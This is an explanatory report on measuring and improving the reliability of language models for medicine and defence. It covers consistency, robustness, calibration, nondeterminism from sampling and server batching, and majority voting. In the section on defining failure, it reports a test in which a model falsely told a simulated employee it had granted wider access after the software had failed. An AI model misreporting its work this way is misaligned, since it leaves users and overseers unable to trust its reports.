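# Making language models reliable enough for medicine and defence

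## What does reliability mean for a language model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone types a question, the program computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete, so the same question can get different answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all work this way.

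Doctors use language models to get advice during consultations and to summarise patients' notes. Patients and some clinics use them to decide who needs care and how soon (triage). Armed forces use them for staff work, intelligence summaries and help with planning. The US Department of War opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the following September, and listed human resources, logistics and contracting among the likely uses. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Officials also use the platform to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. At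 this scale, a small error rate produces many errors. If 2 million people ask one question each and 99% of the answers are right, 20,000 people get a wrong one.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this idea to AI by requiring a reliability claim to have a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. Without these, a statement such as "the model is 95% reliable" has no clear meaning.

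For a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, the hospital might count any invented drug or missing allergy as a failure. The envelope might be adult patients, notes in English, and one named version of the model with one set of instructions. The evidence would be test results and incident records from exactly that configuration. Pan and colleagues stress that such evidence can become invalid when the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches change, so an unannounced update by the vendor can invalidate a claim that was sound the week before.

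Failure is hard to define because a fluent reply can hide an unfinished task. In one test from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a simulated employee asked a model for wider access to an internal application. The software returned an error and the access stayed as it was, but the model told the employee that it had made the change. Anyone who read only that final message would have marked the test as a success.

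Pan and colleagues set an even stricter standard, counting a correct answer as a failure if invalid reasoning led to it. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. A model that declined every question would never fail under this standard, so its success rate has to be reported with the share of cases it declines or hands over.

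Even so, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the engineers' formula does not fit a general-purpose model well. Failure is ambiguous, since a model may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Requests are open-ended, so nobody can specify the mix of requests over which to average a failure rate. Conditions also drift as software, data and users change. These obstacles are probably much smaller for the discharge-summary tool, whose inputs a hospital can restrict, than for a platform on which 2 million people can type anything.

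### Properties that a single score hides

Most published tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, usually with one attempt per question. Reliability also depends on several other properties.

- **Consistency** is how far repeated runs of the same task give the same result, whether right or wrong.
- **Robustness** is how well performance holds when wording, format or irrelevant details change. A model that triages "chest pain since this morning" correctly should do the same with "my chest has hurt since I got up".
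- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.
- **Severity** is how much harm a failure does. A misspelt ward name and a missing penicillin allergy can each count as one error in an accuracy score.

A model can be consistent without being correct, for example if it recommends the same wrong dose in every run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for multi-stage analysis. It gives agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and call software tools, three attempts at each task. On one class of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on about 11% of the tasks. The failures recurred when the agents tried the same tasks again, so a user who reran an agent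 as a check could easily mistake a repeated error for confirmation.

### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose two models each score 90% on a test of 100 questions. Model A always answers the same 90 correctly and gets the other 10 wrong. Model B has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt. Their accuracy is the same, and a single run of the test would not tell them apart.

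Repeated runs distinguish the two models. All-of-k success, written pass^k in the research literature, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts are correct. With five attempts, Model A still answers its 90 questions correctly every time, so its all-of-5 success is 90%. Model B has a 90% chance of being correct on each attempt, so its chance of answering a question correctly all five times is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

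Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which does not depend on whether the answers are right. If p is the share of runs that succeed on one question, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the mean of this over all questions. A question scores 1 if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, so Model A scores 1 on the whole test. Model B scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

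| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Correct on all of 5 attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Correct on at least 1 of 5 attempts | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Model A is easier to make safe. Its ten failures are always on the same questions, so testers can find them, work out what they have in common, and send questions of that kind to a person. Testers can't do this with Model B, because it may fail on any question, including one it answered correctly the day before. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed, identifiable set of failures allows targeted repairs and suitable guardrails.

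This advantage depends on somebody knowing the right answers. Rerunning Model A never exposes an error, because the same wrong answer comes back. Two runs of Model B will give one right and one wrong answer on about 18 questions in 100, so users at least get a warning. Where no answer key exists, as with many questions of military planning, Model A's ten errors could go unnoticed for a long time.

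Model B does better only on the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, called pass@k. That measure suits programming, where an automatic test can pick the working program out of several attempts, but a patient who asks once gets only one answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what a model can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one. It also criticises many papers for reporting only the one-attempt figure, often from a single run.

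One easy mistake in calculating all-of-k success is to raise the overall accuracy to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this works on a given task only if the runs are independent. Across a whole test, every task must also be equally hard for the model. That isn't true for Model A, so the calculation gives 59% when the correct figure is 90%.

The other mistake is to read too much into a few runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of only successes or only failures does not establish a true probability of one or zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved. After five runs, about 59 of Model B's questions would count as consistently solved, although none of them is safe. Its measured outcome consistency would average about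 0.71 instead of 0.64. Five runs make an erratic model look more consistent than it is, so a serious claim needs far more runs.

### The same gap in current models

Real models differ in the same way as A and B. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, ran each model eight times. For five of the eleven models, the table shows the share of tasks passed on all eight attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | All of 4 | All of 8 |
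|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same pass rate on a single attempt, but GLM-5.2 passes all eight attempts on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 does so on none. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores a point lower than both on a single attempt but higher than both when all eight must pass. Claude Opus 5.5 falls between Model A and Model B. If its chance of passing were 69% on every task, it would pass all eight attempts on only about 5% of them. It does so on 44%, so there must be a large group of tasks that it gets right nearly every time, alongside others on which it is erratic.

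Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with 507 simulated business tasks, each run 20 times. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on one attempt to 47.5% on all 20, and Kimi-K3's fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, widening the gap between them from nine points to thirty. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Both benchmarks concern office work, so their percentages are a poor guide to performance in a clinic or a military headquarters. But in those settings too, a ranking by accuracy can probably differ from a ranking by all-of-k success, and a buyer who has seen only the accuracy figures cannot tell whether a model succeeds consistently.

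### Twelve measures across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt so far to measure all these properties together. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics for agents. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
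|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure in every run |
| | Trajectory, by type | Same kinds of action in every run |
| | Trajectory, by order | Same order of actions |
| | Resources | Similar cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions change wording |
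| Predictability | Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Closeness of confidence to the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that do occur |

The scores are meant to exclude capability. Each robustness metric, for instance, is a model's accuracy under disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy drops from 60% to 54% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 90% to 81%.

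The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set each model's sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero where possible. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, and artificial tool failures with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A second language model checked the records for broken rules.

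Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, so an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in different orders.

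Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions hurt their performance more, by an amount that varied considerably between models. This weakness is a problem for medicine because patients often describe the same complaint in different words.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although every agent remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A clinic using such a model might know roughly how often it is wrong but not which answers to doubt.

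Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach a solution and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may also account for some of the result, since a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets the maximum score. They give this explanation for the high consistency of some models on GAIA's hardest tasks. Consistency scores should therefore be read alongside accuracy when judging how dependable a model is.

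On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Like Pan and colleagues, the group calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. It leaves safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The risk figure can also hide grave violations, though less so. The study scores a minor violation as 0.25 and a grave one as 1, so minor violations in 4% of tasks give the same risk, 0.01, as grave ones in 1%, though few hospitals would see the two as equal.

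The study has several limits, most of which the paper lists. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and neither is medical or military. Each benchmark used a single set of tools and instructions for the model, and a different set could give a different profile. A language model judged safety. Running the models at zero temperature may make them look steadier than they are in ordinary use. The newest models in the sample date from spring 2026 and already have successors, though the auditing results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly has not closed.

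The weighting is also open to dispute. The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself an average of three parts. Whether the agent gets the same result twice therefore makes up one ninth of the total, which seems too little for a tool that suggests drug doses. It may be too much for uses where variety is welcome, such as brainstorming, the example Rabanser and colleagues give, or a planning staff's search for several different courses of action. The researchers advise users to choose their own weights and to look at the separate metrics.

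### Would a capable enough model make this unnecessary?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that reliability should improve anyway as accuracy rises, which would make separate measures redundant. A model that is always right is also always consistent, and it can justifiably state full confidence in every answer.

In an appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this argument holds for a perfectly accurate model. They reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and will probably stay far from it as researchers build harder tests. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as A and B do. A model can also score well on a benchmark's original wording but much worse when the wording changes, and its accuracy on the original wording would not show this.

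For a given accuracy, and with independent runs, all-of-k success and outcome consistency are both lowest when errors are spread evenly over all the questions. Model B is therefore as inconsistent as a model with 90% accuracy can be. At 60% accuracy, all-of-5 success can be anywhere from 8% to 60%, so accuracy is a poor guide to it, but at 99% accuracy the range is only 95% to 99%. For consistency, the objection therefore gains force as accuracy approaches 100%, but it has little force at the levels in the auditing and business benchmarks, where the best models succeed on about two attempts in three. It has less force for robustness and severity at any accuracy below 100%, because a 99% score on one set of questions does not show how the model would do if users phrased them differently, or whether the remaining 1% contains a misspelt name or a fatal dose.

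## Why does the same model answer the same question differently?

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word partly by chance. The rest comes from conditions that users rarely see, such as how busy the server is or which version of the model the vendor is running, and from details of the question that should not matter. Fixing one of these causes usually does not fix the others.

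### Random sampling and temperature

At each step a model gives every possible next word a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. A word with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the next word in a triage answer is "urgent" with probability 60% and "routine" with probability 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split is 69% to 31%, and at 0.2 it is 88% to 12%. At zero the software always takes the word with the highest score. A low temperature above zero makes the less likely word rarer but doesn't rule it out. If that word appears, the model continues from it, so one word can change the rest of the answer.

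Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each multiple-choice question to open models ten times and counted it as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers agreed. On a general-knowledge exam, small models (2 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. The average fell from 69% at that setting to 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1. Three larger models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, reached 96% to 99% at their best settings. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, four small models with extra medical training answered between 49% and 96% of the questions consistently.

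Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but average accuracy still barely reflects inconsistency. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama-3-8B-instruct from 0.3 to 1, the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%, while accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%.

Models from 2026 also get stable overall scores while their answers to individual questions vary. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions about patient records. In one set-up the overall score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6, but any two runs earned the same score on only about 90% of the questions in one benchmark and 80% in another. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. The totals were close, but the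 two runs disagreed on 94 records. These included 29 of the 316 that belonged in the review, so anyone relying on a single run would have missed some of those 29 without knowing it.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model on a shared server often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw and should make the answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause to the way servers group requests in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

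The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a word's score is the sum of 1,230 and five 4s. If the computer starts with 1,230 and adds the 4s one at a time, each addition gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so the total stays at 1,230. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 20, and the total is 1,250. If another word has a score of 1,240, the order of the additions changes which word scores higher. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but a model does billions of additions for each word.

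On a server, the effect works as follows.

1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, as a batch, because this uses the chips more efficiently.
2. The size of the batch affects which small programs, called kernels, run on the chip, and how they divide long sums between its cores.
3. A different division adds the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding changes slightly.
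4. The change usually has no visible effect. If two words have almost equal scores, though, it can reverse their ranking.
5. The model continues from the new word, and the two answers diverge from there.

A model's answer to the same question can change with the other requests its server is handling, which the user doesn't control. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that this doesn't explain the differences in ordinary use of a model. It ran the same matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times in a row and got identical results.

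The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word fragments. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, as are most. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school-level maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%) respectively. Accuracy was about 94% to 95% at every load.

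In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on clinical prompts. They sent each prompt 20 times to two small models at temperature zero. When the server handled one request at a time, all 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting gave 20 identical answers. When it was also handling other traffic, 4 of the 12 gave answers that varied. In one case, the answers recommended the same urgent action but gave different kinds of shock as the reason.

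Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, at temperature zero, accuracy and answer length varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation. A hospital that repeats a vendor's test on its own machines may therefore get slightly different results, even with the same model and settings.

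### Updates and hidden settings

Vendors also change the model itself, sometimes without telling users. Even when the version stays fixed, an app such as ChatGPT adds its own instructions, tools and safeguards around the user's question. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with the API, the direct connection that other software uses, by submitting 50 patients' questions three times through each.

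With GPT-5.3, the app asked the patient for more information in 76% of its answers and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 52% for the app and 77% for the API. The GPT-5.4 runs also had web search and extended reasoning switched on, so the change of version may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Clinical content depended less on the route. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added to the question. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of concepts found in both by the number found in either. Pairs from the same route scored about 0.62 to 0.66, and pairs from different routes scored about 0.59 to 0.65. A patient who asked again would have seen nearly as much change in clinical content as one who switched from the app to another product built on the same model.

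Test results can quickly go out of date. Pu and colleagues collected their main data in April 2026, after an update to GPT-5.3 on 16 March and before its successor arrived on 23 April. By August, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-5.4, so they could not include it when they added the app's new health feature to the comparison.

### Wording, option order and irrelevant details

A language model uses every word of the prompt to calculate the probability of each word in its answer. Moving the correct option from B to D, rephrasing a symptom or mentioning a patient's job can therefore change the answer, even though none of these should affect the diagnosis.

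Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for variation with and without such changes. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied these terms to language models, using definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions that the tester has specified in advance. In this study, those conditions were five prompts asking for different styles of medical reasoning.

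To score repeatability of meaning, the researchers converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is (S + 1)/2, where S is the average similarity. For reproducibility, they averaged the vectors of all answers to each prompt and then compared the five averages. A separate internal score, 1 − H/log k, is lower when the model was more undecided while writing. H is the average entropy of the next-word probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, and k is the number of candidate words.

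The test used 518 exam questions and 90 cases of rare disease. It ran each case 100 times with every combination of prompt and model, producing 912,000 answers. The models, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, are now outdated. For GPT-4 on the exam questions, repeatability was no higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones with four of the five prompts, and reproducibility was not related to accuracy either. Answers from Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model, were the most reproducible in meaning.

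Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) applied the method to newer models in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, drawn from Reddit discussions. They asked each question 30 times, and then 30 times in each of five rewordings.

| Model | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 |

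These scores need careful reading because the rescaling gives two unrelated answers a score of 0.5, not zero. GPT-5 also appears more consistent when the question changes than when it stays the same, probably because averaging cancels much of the run-to-run variation before the comparison. A patient, however, gets a single answer rather than the average of 30. The study did not check whether the answers were correct.

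*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) measured variation in wording and meaning separately. Five small models answered 100 health questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and question set, 76% to 99% of the answers had unique wording, while their similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97. Buskila concludes that most of the variation is paraphrase, but warns that this kind of similarity score has a high baseline.

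A score for overall meaning may barely separate "take 5 mg" from "take 50 mg", a tenfold difference in dose, because the sentences are nearly the same. Pu and colleagues counted specific clinical concepts instead and found much less agreement between repeats. For a clinical tool, comparing the diagnosis, dose and level of urgency is more informative than scoring the whole text.

### Agents that take different actions

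An agent can vary in what it does as well as in what it writes. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated patient records and can request tests, drugs and referrals. They chose 50 tasks from the task families that can involve such orders. Two small models attempted each task five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table counts tasks on which the model placed an order in at least one run.

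| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed between runs | Order missing from some runs | Clinical content differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

In one task, Llama recorded the same blood pressure in three ways: "118/77" under the code for the upper reading, 118 under the code for the lower reading, and 77 under the code for the lower reading. In another task, one run requested a gram of magnesium and another filed an observation instead. Some orders went to an address that the record server would reject. The agent still received a success message for these orders, because the benchmark never forwards orders to the server.

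The benchmark's pass-or-fail score did not capture much of this variation. For 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs failed, but the orders differed. A hospital looking only at the score would not see that the agent was making different mistakes across runs.

The study is weaker evidence about capable agents. Both models are small and compressed to run on local hardware, Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and average pass rates were only 18% to 31%. When a model passed a task in all five runs, what it ordered never changed between runs, apart from the wording of a label. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that their results show inconsistency when models fail, and that they would need stronger models to show it when models succeed.

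In three of the table's four rows, most of the tasks whose runs diverged did so at the agent's first step. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes something similar in a company's document-search agent, where the same question led to different search plans in the first round. Two runs could choose different tools or document collections, search for different things, reason differently about the results, or add extra steps. Checking only the final text would not show which of these had happened.

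### What the remedies achieve

**Temperature zero and fixed seeds.** A seed is the starting value for the software's random numbers, so reusing it repeats the same draws. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not run their agents at exactly zero, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.05 cut the share of run pairs with different orders from 78% to 33% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Qwen. Neither setting prevents batching effects, since the clinical prompts whose answers varied under shared traffic also had a fixed seed. Buskila notes that vendors of closed models support seeds only on a best-effort basis.

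**Batch-invariant computation** fixes the order of additions so that other people's requests cannot affect it. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. The method is slower, however. In the company's own test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 to 55 seconds with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing determinism could cut a server's throughput by 56%, and suggested that this might be why operators mostly used the method for debugging and verification.

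The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels but fixed the choice between them in advance, which made answers 4% to 17% slower than normal. The deterministic modes already available in serving software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixed the shape of the batch instead and added 5.4% to 6.9% to the response time. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid the method, at least for organisations that run their own open models. Customers of a closed model depend on the vendor to offer it. Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only within one installation with fixed settings, so changing the hardware can still alter the answers.

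Some vendors let software pin a model, which means requesting a dated version instead of the latest one. This prevents silent updates for as long as the vendor keeps that version available. The evidence that pinning helps is indirect and comes from the reversals Pu and colleagues saw between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Pinning does not reduce variation within a version. GPT-5.4's repeated answers shared only about 62% of their added clinical concepts, even though the researchers held the version constant.

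**Structured inputs and outputs.** Fixed input fields remove some differences in how a question is worded, and a required output format leaves less room for the answer to vary. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.7, open-ended clinical prompts produced 14 to 20 different answers, while a prompt asking only for a laboratory value from a note produced one to three. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted values from technical datasheets and passed all 25 checks in every repeat. That study did not compare structured output with free text, so the format may not be the reason they passed. A strict format also does not guarantee consistent answers, since the blood-pressure entries that differed between Llama's runs were all structured records.

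**Consistency training.** Developers can also train a model on several wordings of each question, adjusting it until its answers all match a target. This may improve accuracy as well as consistency if clinicians have checked the target, but it can spread one mistake to every wording if the target is the model's own answer to the original question. There is little evidence of consistency training's effect in medicine, and ordinary medical training does not reliably make models more consistent. When Pinhanez and colleagues tested models on MedQA at a temperature of 0.3, BioMistral-7B was consistent on 75% of the questions, compared with 79% for the general model it came from, though two medical versions of Llama 3 were more consistent than their general counterparts.

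### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly on 70% of draws. Fixing the draw makes it give the same answer every time, with a 70% chance that the answer is right. Across 100 such questions, expected accuracy is 70% either way, but all-of-5 success rises from 17% (0.7^5) to 70% because the answer no longer varies between attempts. The model now gets the other 30 questions, on average, wrong every time. Fixing the draws turns the erratic Model B from the earlier comparison into the steady Model A.

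At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling, which can make the model more or less accurate. For example, the correct diagnosis might begin with any of three words, each with a probability of just over 23%, while the wrong diagnosis always begins with the same word, at 30%. Sampling would then give the right diagnosis 70% of the time, but temperature zero would give the wrong one every time.

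Making a model deterministic has left its accuracy roughly unchanged in tests. In the maths tests by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.7% to 94.0% with ordinary serving and 93.5% to 94.2% with the deterministic methods. A model can also be consistently wrong. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered 98% of the general-knowledge questions consistently, but its consistent answer was wrong for 18% of all the questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several small models on reworded clinical questions. Gemma 2, released in 2024, was the most consistent and the least accurate, with accuracy of 33.0% to 43.5%.

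Determinism is still valuable for other reasons. Investigators can replay the exact answer that preceded an incident, and engineers can tell whether a change to the instructions, rather than chance, altered a result. Both uses suit hospitals and armed forces, which have to account for their decisions.

Fixing the random draws removes the warning that users get when repeated answers disagree. Methods such as voting depend on that variation. In a simulated military crisis, repeated runs of a model can recommend different moves, but staff using fixed draws would see only one of them, however often they asked.

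## Does taking a vote among several answers make the result more reliable?

Voting makes the result more reliable when a model's mistakes vary from run to run. It can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and it lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Voting among different models helps less when they fail on the same questions, which they often do.

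### How a vote works

The basic method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several answers at a temperature above zero, and keeps the most common final answer. The reasoning can differ between runs because only the final answers count. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on a set of school maths problems, up from 56.5% with a single answer at temperature zero. PaLM is long out of date, but the method is still widely used. A vote among different models works the same way, with each model answering once.

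Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number or a letter. Wang and colleagues had software pick out whatever followed the words "The answer is". They limited the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, and suggested that free text would need a way to measure whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before the vote, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as the same diagnosis. A second model can do the grouping, or the prompt can ask for fixed fields so that the vote is taken on each field. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three copies of an agent answer the same request, and the software takes a separate majority on each code in the answer.

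Voting on each field separately can produce an answer that no run gave. Suppose one run recommends drug A, 500 mg, by mouth; another recommends drug A, 10 mg, by injection; and a third recommends drug B, 500 mg, by injection. The vote then produces drug A, 500 mg, by injection, which might be dangerous. The voting step can also fail, and, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* points out, adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below that of the voting step.

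### The arithmetic

If each run has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of five are right is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. For p = 0.8 this is 94.2%. The table compares that case with three others.

| How often a single run is right | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every question | 80% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |
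| Never on 10% of questions, 89% of the time on the rest | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| Always on 80% of questions, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 45% of the time on every yes-or-no question | 45% | 41% | 31% |

The first three models have the same accuracy on a single run, so an ordinary test score can't show which of them would gain from a vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general rule for yes-or-no votes. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches but never passes the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

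When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% of the time each, a vote among many answers will nearly always be right. Errors spread across several wrong answers are therefore much less harmful than errors that favour one.

Voting mostly removes an error that appears in one run out of five, but makes an error that appears in four runs out of five more frequent. Taking the majority of five answers raises the erratic Model B's accuracy from 90% to 99.1%, and its chance of being right five times in a row from 59% to 96%. The steady Model A stays at 90% on both measures.

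### What newer models gain

The gains from voting have shrunk on easy tests because recent models make few mistakes on them. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled up to 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 models and had a second model choose the most consistent one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points, or one question, on a sample of 250 questions that require combining several documents.

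Voting among 15 answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a maths test from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers this poor value for about 15 times the tokens (the word fragments that vendors charge for). But it also eliminated four out of five errors, which could be worth the price for drug doses. The evidence is thin, since the test has only 500 problems and the gain is at most eight of them.

Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on each problem, and found that the vote made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems. Two signals that take little compute, the agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty over each word, did not show which problems would benefit from a vote.

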